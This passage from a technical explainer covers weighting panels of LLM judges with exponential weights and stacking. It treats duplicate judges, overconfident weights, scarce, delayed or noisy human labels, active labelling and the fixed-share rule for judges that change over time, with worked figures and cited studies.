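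The weights also depend on how many times each judge appears in the list. If the company enters judge A twice, A's combined starting share rises from one third to one half, and its weight relative to each other judge stays twice what it would have been for the rest of the run. In the example with four answers, A finished with 66% of the weight. With a duplicate, each copy would finish with 40%, and the two together with 79%. Either figure could be misread as a change in A's performance, which is the same in both cases.

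This doubling equals a head start of ln 2, or 0.69, in total log loss. It therefore matters when there are few labels or the judges' total losses are close, but has little effect when the totals differ by 20.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which duplicate models make predictions worse. The data came from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4, and the candidate models were eight normal distributions with means from 1 to 8, so the model with mean 3 was the closest. With 15 data points, adding more copies of the model with mean 4 shifted the weights toward it and made the predictions less accurate.

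One remedy they mention is to give similar models smaller starting weights. If B and C are near-copies, the company could start A at 50% and B and C at 25% each. The regret limit under log loss would then be 0.69 against A and 1.39 against B or C. The company needs only a rough idea of which judges are similar, and a wrong guess does little harm.

### Equally good judges rarely share the weight

Suppose two judges have the same expected log loss, but their losses on a typical answer differ. If the difference on one answer has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the answers are independent, the difference between their total losses behaves like a random walk. Its expected value stays at zero, but its standard deviation after n answers is 0.3 × √n.

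*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) gives the general approximation for two models that are both wrong. The log of the models' likelihood ratio is roughly normal, with a mean and variance that grow in proportion to the number of observations. For equally good judges, the mean is zero and only the variance grows.

One judge has more than 95% of the weight when the totals differ by more than ln 19, or 2.94. After 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of the difference is 9.5, so this happens about three times in four.

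| Labelled answers | Chance that one judge has over 95% | Chance that one judge has over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 88% |

The weights depend on the total difference, which tends to grow with more labels, even though the average difference per answer gets closer to zero.

The weights are less likely to settle on one judge by chance when the judges resemble each other. If the standard deviation were 0.05, as it might be for near-copies, there would be only about a 6% chance that one judge had more than 95% of the weight after 1,000 answers. Judges with independent errors have a larger standard deviation, so this is most likely to happen when blending the judges would help the most.

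Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this behavior because biologists kept finding near-certain support for conflicting evolutionary trees when they analyzed the same data in different ways. In their simplest example, a coin is fair, and two equally wrong models give heads a probability of 40% and 60%. After 1,000 tosses, only 27% of datasets leave the first model with a probability between 1% and 99%. After a million tosses, fewer than 1% do.

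They then made one model slightly better, so that the two gave probabilities of 42% and 60%. After 1,000 tosses, the method still assigned the worse model a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The better model eventually wins, but the method becomes overconfident before it is reliable. This overconfidence occurred only when the models were wrong in opposite directions. When they gave 40% and 42%, the better one dominated.

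Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in published research. An influential macroeconomic study had compared nine versions of a model, and one had a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resampled datasets, one version had a probability above 99%, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. In a brain-imaging study with 25 subjects, one brain region had a published probability of 100%, but that probability sometimes moved to a different region.

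Their analysis of linear regression shows that overconfidence is likely when the models describe the data very differently, are flexible in ways they don't share, or understate how much the data vary. Overconfident judges resemble the last case. Suppose two judges with independent errors are each right 80% of the time. If both state 80% confidence, one of them has more than 95% of the weight after 100 answers in about 66% of runs. If both state 99%, this happens in about 93% of runs.

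None of this violates the regret bound, because following either of two equally good judges gives about the same expected loss. The danger is that the company cancels its contract with the provider of the judge with the lower weight. In the run of 200 answers, C's total loss was 6 lower than B's. If the difference per answer had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in totals would run from −2.3 to 14.3. B could easily be as good as C, even though C's weight was 403 times B's.

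Huggins and Miller (2023) propose averaging the weights over many resampled datasets. If the comparison included only B and C, this would reduce C's share to about 90%. That figure would be less misleading on a dashboard, but the regret bound applies only to the original weights.

### Good predictions from misleading weights

Suppose half of the answers pass, and one judge gives every answer a 20% chance of passing while another gives every answer 80%. Each judge has an expected log loss of 0.92. With equal weights, their combined prediction is 50%, which has an expected log loss of 0.69. The combination is better than either judge because it matches the actual pass rate.

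*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses the same pair of models to introduce a more serious problem. In its main experiments, the outcome depended on only four of the available inputs. About half of the data points contained random noise, and in the rest the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. The candidate models were regressions of increasing complexity, and each assumed the same amount of noise at every data point.

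The best single model used only those four inputs, but the weights moved to more complex models that fitted the noise. Until about 100 observations, the combination's squared error was roughly three times the best model's. But under log loss, the combination beat that model by more than 30 after about 90 observations. It predicted the exact zeros with great precision and gained more there than it lost on the noisy points.

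Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. If the data came from one of the candidate models, the chance that the combination would beat that model by K or more in total log loss would be at most exp(−K). For a lead of 30, that is about one in ten trillion, so the lead is strong evidence that the models are wrong.

This problem affects a small panel less. At a learning rate of 1, the combined score's total log loss can't be lower than that of the judge with the lowest total, because W(T) in the regret proof is an average and can't exceed its largest term. But a company that applies exponential weights to hundreds of fitted formulas is closer to the situation in the regression experiment. The combined probabilities may be good even if the formula with the most weight would do badly on its own, in which case the company should keep the combination rather than deploy that formula alone.

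Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses a lower learning rate from the data. For each candidate rate between 0 and 1, it computes the expected total log loss of predicting each outcome with a single expert drawn at random according to the weights. It then picks the rate with the lowest loss. A single expert's prediction can't benefit from averaging, so this loss is low only if the weight is on experts that are good individually.

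The *mixability gap* is the expected loss of a randomly drawn judge minus the loss of the combined score. On the second answer in the four-answer example, a randomly drawn judge has an expected log loss of 1.10 and the combined score has a log loss of 0.74, so the gap is 0.37. AdaHedge uses this gap to set its learning rate. If the gap keeps growing, the weight is still spread over judges that disagree.

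In one regression example, SafeBayes set the learning rate to about 0.4 and avoided most of the overfitting. But Grünwald and van Ommen recommend the ordinary rate of 1 for anyone who cares only about log loss, so the company can keep that rate for its combined score. A rate of 0.1 would raise the regret limit for two judges from 0.69 to 6.9.

A lower fixed rate would also only delay the problem of ties. At a rate of 0.1, two equally good judges need 100 times as many labels to reach the same imbalance, so the three-in-four chance applies after 100,000 answers instead of 1,000.

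Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes and three other ways to choose the learning rate. They checked how often the resulting ranges for a parameter contained its best value. A method designed to get that frequency right generally did best, but in some examples the model was too wrong for any of the four to fix. Lowering the learning rate therefore doesn't reliably make the weights meaningful.

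### Stacking weights target the best blend

*Stacking* chooses weights to minimise the loss of the combined prediction. Yao and colleagues extended it from single-number predictions to full probability distributions. Their version has three steps:

1. For each data point, fit every model to all the other points.
2. Record the probability that each model gives to the point left out.
3. Find the weights, none of them negative and summing to one, for which the blended probabilities have the lowest total log loss.

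Stacking tests each model on points left out of its fitting, so that a model can't gain weight by memorising the data. A judge that has never seen the human labels doesn't need refitting, so for such judges stacking finds the best fixed blend on past answers. A judge recalibrated on those labels has to be refitted without the left-out points.

Stacking weights and exponential weights can differ greatly when passing is like a fair coin toss. If each answer has a 50% chance of passing, and one judge always predicts 40% and the other 60%, an equal blend predicts 50%. After 1,000 answers, stacking would give each judge a weight between about 35% and 65% in 95% of runs. Exponential weighting would usually give one judge more than 99%, raising the expected log loss per answer from the equal blend's 0.693 to 0.714.

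Stacking also solves the problem of duplicates, since a second copy of a judge adds no new blends. In the example with eight normal distributions, the extra copies changed stacking's predictions only by small numerical differences. Stacking had a better log score than Bayesian averaging, except when there were very few data points.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on statistical models written by a language model. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B received a description of each problem and wrote 250 candidate programs. The task was to predict annual losses from natural hazards in US counties, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. The paper's version of stacking penalizes departures from the Bayesian weights. The last two columns show the log score on the test counties, where higher is better.

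| Hazard | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Bayesian score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% | 76% and 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 100% | 59% and 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 67% and 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Bayesian averaging put almost all the weight on one model each time, while stacking spread the weight and predicted about equally well. For hurricanes and wildfires, stacking gave the most weight to a different model than Bayesian averaging did. Two methods can therefore predict almost equally well and still disagree about which model is best. For floods, the identical scores suggest that the two models sharing the weight make nearly the same predictions, so how the weight is split between them means little.

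These tests are small and cover statistical models rather than judges, and they don't show that stacking predicts better. Bhide and colleagues also say their results don't establish that the stacking weights capture the true uncertainty.

Stacking weights are also easy to misread, because each judge's weight depends on the other judges in the blend. If judge C repeats judge B's probabilities with added noise, the best blend may give C zero weight, even if C would be the second-best judge on its own. If two judges are exact duplicates, any split of their combined weight works equally well. Yao and colleagues also found that stacking was unstable when there was very little data relative to the models' complexity.

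### What to report beside the weights

The company should publish the learning rate, the loss and the starting weights, because readers can't interpret the weights without them. It should also state any minimum share. For example, in Ghari and colleagues' method for judges, each of the two sources keeps a share of at least ε/2, where ε is a small constant. If ε were 0.1, a source with no exponential weight left would still have a share of 5%.

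Four other measurements provide information that the weights leave out: each judge's average loss, the differences between judges with confidence intervals, the correlations between their errors, and the effect of removing each judge. In the example below, judge A is 80% accurate, a second judge is an exact duplicate of A, and judge B is 70% accurate with independent errors. Half of the answers are good, and each judge states its true accuracy as its confidence. The table shows typical results after 200 labelled answers.

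| Judge | Weight | Average log loss | Excess over A, with 95% interval | Error correlation with A | Loss of the best combination without this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.500 | – | – | 0.447 |
| Duplicate of A | 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.447 |
| B | almost 0% | 0.611 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0 | 0.500 |

The best combination of all three judges has a loss of 0.447. B has practically no weight, but it is the only judge whose removal makes the best combination worse. The company could switch off either copy of A without increasing this loss.

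The average losses should be compared with a baseline. Always predicting 50% would give an average loss of 0.693 here, and A and B both have lower losses, so both are useful. The same comparison would show that no judge is useful in the panel with losses of 150, 160 and 170.

The intervals should come from the differences between two judges' losses on the same answers. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of answers. In the table, A has about four billion times B's weight, yet the interval for the average difference nearly includes zero. Answers from the same conversation aren't independent, so if there are any, the company should resample whole conversations, much as Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of their economic data.

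Error correlations help explain the last column. A correlation of 1 between two equally accurate judges means one is redundant. But a low correlation isn't enough to make a judge useful, since a judge that guesses at random also has independent errors.

The removal test has to refit the combination without the judge and measure its loss on labels not used in the fitting. The combination should be able to benefit from several judges, as a logistic regression or the best blend can. Removing a judge from plain exponential weights mostly reproduces the comparison of total losses. In the company's run, removing B would have lowered the total loss from 99.1 to 98.7, only because the method would have had one fewer candidate to rule out.

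*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) similarly treats a new judge as worth adding if it provides information that can be learned from the available labels and confirmed with separate validation labels. With only 50 labels, a logistic regression on nine judges may do worse than one on three judges, even if all nine would help with 5,000 labels.

The company should also test removing similar judges as a group. Each copy of A looks worthless when the other remains, but removing both would raise the loss from 0.447 to 0.611.

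## Where do the losses come from when human labels are scarce?

Exponential weights updates the judges' weights using their losses, which it can compute only for answers with human labels. Suppose the company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, five judges grade all of them, and human raters can check only 500. The method learns its weights from those 500 answers and also uses the weights to score the other 9,500, but the regret bounds so far don't cover the unlabeled answers.

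### Choosing answers at random

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) calls this problem *label-efficient prediction*. For each answer, the method asks for a human label with probability s, here 5%. If it gets a label, it divides each judge's loss by s before updating the weights. Otherwise it records a loss of zero for every judge.

The recorded loss equals the judge's true loss on average, although it is nearly always wrong for a single answer. If judge A's loss on an answer is 0.3, the method records 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.3. This holds for every answer, including those nobody ends up checking, so the recorded totals are unbiased estimates of the judges' total losses on all 10,000 answers.

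For convex losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound follows from the earlier argument with one change:

1. The cancellation works for recorded losses as it does for true ones, and limits the first part of the regret to (ln N) / η.
2. The penalty for missing curvature is at most η/2 times the weighted average of the squared recorded losses.
3. A squared recorded loss is loss²/s² with probability s and zero otherwise, so its expected value is loss²/s, which is at most 1/s. Over T answers, the expected penalty is at most ηT / (2s).
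4. The sum of the two parts is smallest at η = √(2s ln N / T), where it equals √(2T ln N / s).

If S = sT is the expected number of labels, the average regret per answer is at most √(2 ln N / S). For five judges and 500 labels, this bound is 0.08. For a given S, the bound doesn't depend on the number of answers, so 500 labels give the same guarantee for 10,000 answers as for a million.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that no method can improve on this rate for every loss. They use two experts and labels that behave like tosses of a coin whose bias is too small to detect reliably from S labels. Any method has an average regret of at least 0.14 / √S on some sequence, or 0.006 for 500 labels.

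### A faster rate for squared loss

Squared loss again allows a much better guarantee. If the answers are independent draws from one source and the company averages its successive predictors, as before, a learning rate of 1/2 keeps the expected excess loss on a new answer to at most 2 ln N / S, or 0.0064. If it uses only the latest weights instead of averaging, the limit from Høgsgaard and colleagues is 0.013.

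Random labelling gives the rate of 2 ln N / S even if the answers aren't independent draws. The ordinary bound limits the total regret on the labelled answers to 2 ln N. The coin tosses that decide which answers are labelled don't depend on the answers, so the expected regret on the labelled answers is s times the expected regret on all of them. The expected total regret on all answers is therefore at most 2 ln N / s, and the expected average regret is at most 2 ln N / S.

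| Loss | Assumption about the answers | Limit on average regret | N = 5, S = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss in [0, 1] | None | √(2 ln N / S) | 0.080 |
| Squared loss, latest weights | Independent draws | 4 ln N / (S + 1) | 0.013 |
| Squared loss, averaged predictors | Independent draws | 2 ln N / S | 0.0064 |
| Squared loss, random labelling | None | 2 ln N / S | 0.0064 |

For the last row, the company must apply the learning rate of 1/2 to the original losses. Dividing them by 0.05 first would make the effective learning rate 10, far above the safe limit. When s is the same for every answer, dividing the losses by s has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so the company can run the ordinary method on the labelled answers. The division matters when some answers are more likely to be labelled than others.

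These limits are averages over the coin tosses, and an unlucky set of labels can lead to a much worse result. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a bound for convex losses that holds with a chosen probability. With five judges, 500 labels and a probability of 95%, it guarantees only that the average regret is at most 0.77. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 30,000 labels. For independent draws, *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) shows that the averaged predictor has an expected excess loss of order 1/S but deviations of order 1/√S.

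### Labels that the company did not choose at random

Companies often check the answers that customers complain about, which can shift weight to the less accurate judge. Suppose 80% of answers are good. Judge A passes 95% of the good ones and half of the bad ones, so it is right 86% of the time. Judge C passes 75% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so it is right 78% of the time. If 80% of the answers that draw complaints are bad, A is right on 59% of those and C on 87%. Exponential weights would then give C more weight, even though A is more accurate overall.

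The company can still label suspicious answers more often if it records each answer's probability of being labeled. For example, it could label 20% of the answers that most judges fail and 2% of the rest, then divide each loss by the matching probability, 0.2 or 0.02. *Metric Match* (2026) describes related work that uses this idea, called importance sampling, to estimate a judge's agreement with humans more precisely. But weighting can't account for answers that had no chance of being labeled.

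### Apple's ensemble of a small and a large judge

The closest published system, which Ghari and colleagues at Apple described in November 2026, has to limit both human labels and calls to its large judge. It has two layers of weights. The inner layer blends the large judge's rating with the small model's, and the outer layer selects either that blend or the small model's rating alone.

For each item, the method works as follows:

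1. The small model gives a rating.
2. With probability ψ, the method also calls the large judge and issues the blended rating. Otherwise it issues the small model's rating.
3. With probability s, it asks a human for a rating.
4. If a human rating arrives, it updates the weights.

The calling probability is ψ = (1 − ε) × (the blend's share of the outer weights) + ε/2. The constant ε keeps the method calling the large judge occasionally even when the blend has done badly, so that it can detect whether the large judge has become useful.

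The method can compute the small model's loss whenever a human label arrives, which happens with probability s, so it divides that loss by s. It can compute the blend's loss only when it has both a human label and the large judge's output, which happens with probability sψ, so it divides that loss by sψ. It then multiplies each outer weight by exp(−η × estimated loss), as usual. It updates the inner weights, which don't have to sum to one, by gradient descent, subtracting η times the estimated gradient of the blend's loss.

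For example, suppose s is 0.1, ψ is 0.5 and η is 0.01. On one labelled item the blend has a loss of 0.2 and the small model 0.3. If the method called the large judge, the estimated losses are 4 for the blend and 3 for the small model, so the blend loses more weight even though it did better. If the method didn't call the large judge, the estimates are 0 and 3. The estimates average 2 and 3 over both cases, which is the correct order, but the method needs many labels for this noise to average out.

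Ghari and colleagues compare the method with the best fixed blend, whose inner weights are ω*. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and G limits the size of the gradient, the expected regret is at most

(2 ln 2 + ‖ω*‖²) / (2η) + εT + η(1 + ε + G²)T / (sε).

If η shrinks as T^(−2/3) and ε as T^(−1/3), all three terms grow as T^(2/3). The bound on average regret then falls as T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many items.

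This result assumes that humans label a fixed share of the items. If the number of labels S stays fixed instead, s equals S/T and the last term becomes η(1 + ε + G²)T² / (Sε). With the same settings for η and ε, that term grows as T^(5/3), faster than the number of items, so the bound becomes useless. The company could choose η and ε to suit S, but the limit on average regret would then shrink only as S^(−1/3) and no longer improve with T. For an equal blend, absolute error, ratings between 0 and 1, and 500 labels, that limit is about 0.55.

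The main test used 10,320 AI-generated images with human quality ratings. A tenth of these were test images, and humans labelled 10% of those, or about 103. The small model was a version of Gemma-3-4B and the large judge was Qwen-3-VL-32B. The method called the large judge on every image, so this test doesn't show whether random calls can save money.

The ensemble's rank correlation averaged 0.336 over 1,000 runs, compared with 0.315 for the small model and 0.257 for the large judge. The 95% interval for the ensemble's lead over the large judge was 0.047 to 0.111. Ghari and colleagues give no interval for the ensemble's smaller lead over the small model. They also don't report results for a plain average of the two ratings, so the gain may come from averaging rather than from learning the weights.

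The theorem can't explain the gain either. With the settings used, η = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the last term of the bound is at least 1.1 per item, more than the largest possible loss. An evaluator who can call the large judge every time would get a better guarantee from the eleven fixed blends described earlier. Under squared loss, with 103 random labels, the bound on their average regret is 2 ln 11 / 103, or about 0.047.

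A second test, on news summaries, combined GPT-OSS-120B with small models of different quality. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings.

| Small model | Small model alone | Large judge alone | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.143 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.436 | 0.439 | 0.477 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.480 | 0.439 | 0.486 |

The ensemble nearly matched the large judge when the small model was poor, and it gained most when the two were equally good. The first result is better evidence that the weights adapt, since the poor model would probably have made an equal blend worse. More human labels raised the correlations only slightly but made the results much less variable from run to run.

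The company can reduce its use of judges, rather than labels, by consulting a random subset of the panel. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, consult M of N experts in each round and obtain a regret of order √((N/M) × T ln N). Consulting one judge in five would raise the bound by a factor of about 2.2, if a human still labelled every answer.

### Labelling where judges disagree

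A label changes the judges' relative weights only if their losses differ. If all five judges pass an answer with a hard vote, they have the same loss whatever the human verdict, so their relative weights stay the same. This suggests using labels on answers the judges disagree about.

Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, do this with exponential weights. For pass-or-fail verdicts, if the judges that pass an answer hold a share a of the weight, the method requests a label with probability a(1 − a), or with a slowly falling minimum probability if that is higher, but never when all the judges agree. The value of a(1 − a) is 24% when the weight splits 60% to 40%, and 9% when it splits 90% to 10%. The method divides each observed loss by the probability with which it requested the label, so the loss estimates remain unbiased wherever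 the judges disagree.

Its expected regret is at most 2√(2T ln N), which is 113 for five judges and 1,000 answers. The comparable bound when every answer is labelled is 40. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) shows that raising the labelling probability to 4a(1 − a) + η/3, capped at 1, removes this difference. When the number of answers is known, the bound on expected regret is then the same as with every label, 28.4 in this example.

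The number of labels saved depends on how clearly one expert on the panel outperforms the others. Castro and colleagues show that if one expert's expected error rate is always lower than the others' by at least Δ, the number of labels needed for T answers is roughly √T / Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. With a gap of five percentage points and 10,000 answers, this formula gives 40,000 labels, so it doesn't guarantee any saving. At the same gap, the formula gives fewer labels than answers only after about 160,000 answers. Without a clear best expert, the number of labels may grow in proportion to the number of answers.

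Karimi and colleagues tested their method on classifiers rather than language-model judges. On two image datasets, with 80 and 102 models of widely varying accuracy, it needed about 2.5 times fewer labels than the best competing method to identify the best model reliably. On a dataset about emotions in text, with eight models that were 88% to 92% accurate, it needed only 1.2 times fewer. A panel of judges probably resembles the eight similar models more closely, so the company should expect a modest reduction in labels.

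Karimi and colleagues' method would never have collected a label where Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong verdict. These shared errors don't increase the regret, because the best judge makes them too, but the company would not learn that the whole panel was failing.

To find such errors, the company can label a small random share of the unanimous answers. If the judges agree on 8,000 of the 10,000 answers, labelling 2% of those takes about 160 labels. If 5% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, the sample would contain about eight errors, giving a 95% interval for the error rate of roughly 2% to 8%. These labels can also affect the weights if the company has added an expert that can disagree with the unanimous judges, such as a logistic regression that uses length.

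The best single judge may also differ between topics. In *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022) let the choice of model depend on the item. On one image dataset, they report using less than 10% of the labels that the strongest competing method needed. They also worked with classifiers.

### Returning to old answers

The company can decide later whether to label an answer. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models and can request feedback on any past prompt. At regular intervals, the system picks the past prompt that adds the most information to those already labelled. This protects it when the prompts that arrive at labelling time happen to be unlike the others.

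With m requests for feedback and d numerical features describing each prompt, the average regret is of order d/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wei and colleagues prove that no method can do better than order √(d/m) on every problem of this kind. Regret here is measured against the best model for each prompt, which is a more demanding comparison than the single best judge. But the guarantee assumes that each model's expected quality is linear in the features, and it can fail if that is wrong. Exponential weights with random labels doesn't need this assumption.

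Labels can also improve the judges themselves, but the best labels for this may differ from the best ones for estimating losses. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised an agreement coefficient by 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of the gain came from the first four, one for each grade. Labels for the three passages that a search engine ranked highest made almost no difference. A set with one example of each grade helps show a judge how human raters distinguish the grades, but the average loss on that set is a biased estimate of the loss on typical answers.

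### Using the judges' consensus as the label

The cheapest substitute for a human label is the judges' majority verdict, and *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* uses a weighted version of it. For each item, the method selects the cheapest set of models whose weighted vote is predicted to be accurate enough, then rewards each model that agrees with the result. It skips this update when it consults only one model, because that model would always match the result. On a set of exam questions, the method was more accurate than a vote of all the models and cost about 40% less. On film reviews, it halved the cost and lost 0.17% in accuracy.

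These results show that consensus can work well when the majority is usually right. According to the paper, the true label would be better if it were available.

If the company uses consensus labels with exponential weights, the regret bound still holds, but regret is measured against the consensus. The method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the judge that agrees most with the majority, but that judge may not be the one that agrees most with humans.

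Computing losses against the majority vote can give too much weight to judges that nearly copy each other. In the earlier panel, where C nearly copies B, B and C each agree with the majority on 98.4% of the answers, and A on only 69.6%. Under squared loss with a learning rate of 1/2, B and C would each have about 1.8 million times A's weight after 100 typical answers, although all three judges are equally accurate. The combined score's mean squared error against the true labels would be 0.192, compared with 0.125 for the plain average.

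If the consensus differs from the human label on a fraction d of the answers, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then using consensus labels instead of human ones changes the method's average loss and the comparator's by at most d each. The average regret against human labels is therefore at most 2d higher than the average regret against the consensus. With these near-copies, the majority is wrong 19% of the time, so the bound on this increase is 0.38. If the majority were wrong 1% of the time, the bound would be 0.02.

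### Mistakes in human labels

The same limit applies when human labels contain mistakes, but random mistakes do less harm than the limit suggests. Suppose raters record the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, regardless of the answer or the judges. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time would appear wrong 26% of the time, and one that is wrong 30% of the time would appear wrong 34% of the time. The gap between their error rates would appear to shrink from ten percentage points to eight, so the method would need about 1.6 times as many labels to distinguish the judges, but their order would stay the same.

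Noise has a greater effect on probabilities. A judge that is always right would have an average log loss of 0.47 against these labels if it were always 99% confident, and 0.33 if it were always 90% confident. The method therefore learns to predict the label a rater will record, which is less certain than whether the answer is good.

A judge that shares the raters' mistakes can appear more accurate than a better judge. Suppose the hurried raters who favor long answers wrongly pass 10% of all answers, and judge B makes exactly the same mistakes. Judge A catches these answers but wrongly fails 5% of all answers, so its true error rate is 5% and B's is 10%. Measured against the raters' labels, A appears to be wrong 15% of the time and B never. Under squared loss, B would have about 1,800 times A's weight after 100 typical labels.

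More labels from the same raters would only strengthen the wrong preference. Fifty random labels from careful experts may be more useful than 500 from hurried raters. With five judges and squared loss, the upper bound on average regret is 0.064 for the 50 careful labels and 0.0064 for the 500 hurried ones, but the hurried raters' mistakes can add as much as 0.2.

If raters' mistakes are random, it is usually better to label more answers than to label the same ones repeatedly. With a 10% error rate, the majority of three raters is wrong 2.8% of the time. But 300 ratings produce only 100 majority labels, and it would take about 215 to distinguish two judges as well as 300 single labels do. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that a sufficiently large budget can favour labelling more items under particular assumptions about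 two-way comparisons. Repeated labels are still useful for measuring how often raters disagree.

That measurement helps separate noisy labels from poor judges. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify how language models respond when users disagree with them. In one category, the judge's agreement with a human, corrected for chance, was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two humans, which suggests that the task is difficult. Noise in the human labels can't explain all of the judge's errors, though, because when both humans agreed on one of the four possible labels, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. Merging the four labels into two raised the match to 85%.

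### Several acceptable labels

Sometimes raters disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. Two chatbot answers may be equally good, or a rating of 4 may be as defensible as a 5. If the company records only one reasonable verdict, a judge that chooses another incurs a loss it shouldn't.

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) shows how much a learner's regret can depend on the feedback it gets. The paper counts a prediction as correct if it belongs to the set of acceptable labels, and compares the learner with rules that try to predict the whole set. If the learner sees only one acceptable label for each item, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of items, T, even when there are only three rules. If it also learns whether its own prediction was acceptable, its regret grows only slightly faster than √T. If it sees the whole set, its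 regret can stay constant for some collections of rules, including those three.

The ordinary regret bound still holds in the first case, because loss is defined against the single label the rater recorded. To measure whether verdicts are acceptable, the company should ask raters to mark every acceptable rating, or let them declare a tie between two answers. It can then give each judge zero loss for any acceptable verdict.

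### Late labels

Human labels may arrive days after the judges' verdicts. Exponential weights depends only on total losses, so a late label eventually produces the same weights as a prompt one. The extra loss comes from the answers the company scores with old weights while it waits for the label.

The company can limit this loss by running separate copies of the method and assigning answers to them in turn. If the label for each answer arrives before the method has to score the 51st answer after it, 51 copies are enough for each copy to have all its earlier labels before its next prediction. With three judges and log loss, each copy has a regret of at most ln 3, so the total is at most 51 ln 3, or about 56. Over 10,000 fully labelled answers, that is about 0.0056 per answer.

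The company must store each judge's original prediction and score it when the label arrives. Running a newer version of the judge on the old answer would score the wrong prediction. The company should also check whether some kinds of answers take longer to label. If raters finish easy answers in a day and difficult ones in a week, the latest weights will depend too heavily on the easy answers until the other labels arrive.

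## Does the guarantee survive changing judges and models trained on the score?

The regret bound still holds when a judge changes, but it compares the aggregator only with the best single judge over the whole run, which is a weak standard if different judges are best at different times.

Updating a judge's model can change its rankings. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a reviewer of proposals, 59% of the top-ranked 30% changed, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026). The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them.

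Updating a judge can also reduce its agreement with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares successive versions of essay-grading judges. All five updates changed how severely the judge marked. Agreement with human scores rose after two updates, fell after two and did not clearly change after one. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

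### Why a good record slows recovery

Suppose judge C has an average log loss of 0.45 and judge B has 0.50. After 2,000 labels, C's total loss is 100 lower, so B has e⁻¹⁰⁰ times C's weight. The provider then updates C, raising its average loss to 0.60. B now gains 0.10 on C per label, so it needs 1,000 labels to catch up. At 300 labels a week, that takes more than three weeks.

After those 3,000 labels, both judges have a total loss of 1,500, and exponential weights has about the same. Using C before the update and B after it would have given a total loss of only 1,400. If C had been ahead for twice as long, B would have needed twice as many labels to catch up.

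### The fixed-share rule

*Fixed share*, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced, prevents any judge's weight from becoming this small. After each label, it works as follows:

1. Update the weights as usual and rescale them to sum to one.
2. Take a small fraction α, the *sharing rate*, from every weight.
3. Divide the amount collected equally among the N judges.

A judge's new weight is therefore (1 − α) × its updated weight + α/N. With five judges (N = 5) and a sharing rate of α = 0.002, no weight can fall below 0.0004. If the other three judges have negligible weight and the losses stay close to their averages, B has about 0.8% of the weight when the provider updates C. B then catches up with C after about 45 labels instead of 1,000.

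Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, explain the bound by treating fixed share as a Bayesian mixture over sequences of judges. One such sequence uses C for the first 2,000 answers and B for the next 1,000. The starting weight of a sequence with m changes has three parts:

- The first judge contributes a factor of 1/N.
- Each change contributes α/N, for making a change and choosing that particular judge.
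- Each of the other T − 1 − m steps contributes 1 − α.

As with unequal starting weights for single judges, the regret against a sequence is at most ln(1 / its starting weight). This gives

(m + 1) ln N + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The best sharing rate for this bound is m/(T − 1), where m is the number of changes and T is the number of answers. With five judges, 1,000 answers and two changes, the bound's three terms are 4.8, 12.4 and 2.0, which add up to about 19, or 0.019 per answer. The ordinary bound is 1.6, but it only covers comparison with using one judge for every answer. In the example with 3,000 labels, one change and five judges, fixed share has a total loss of at most about 1,412.

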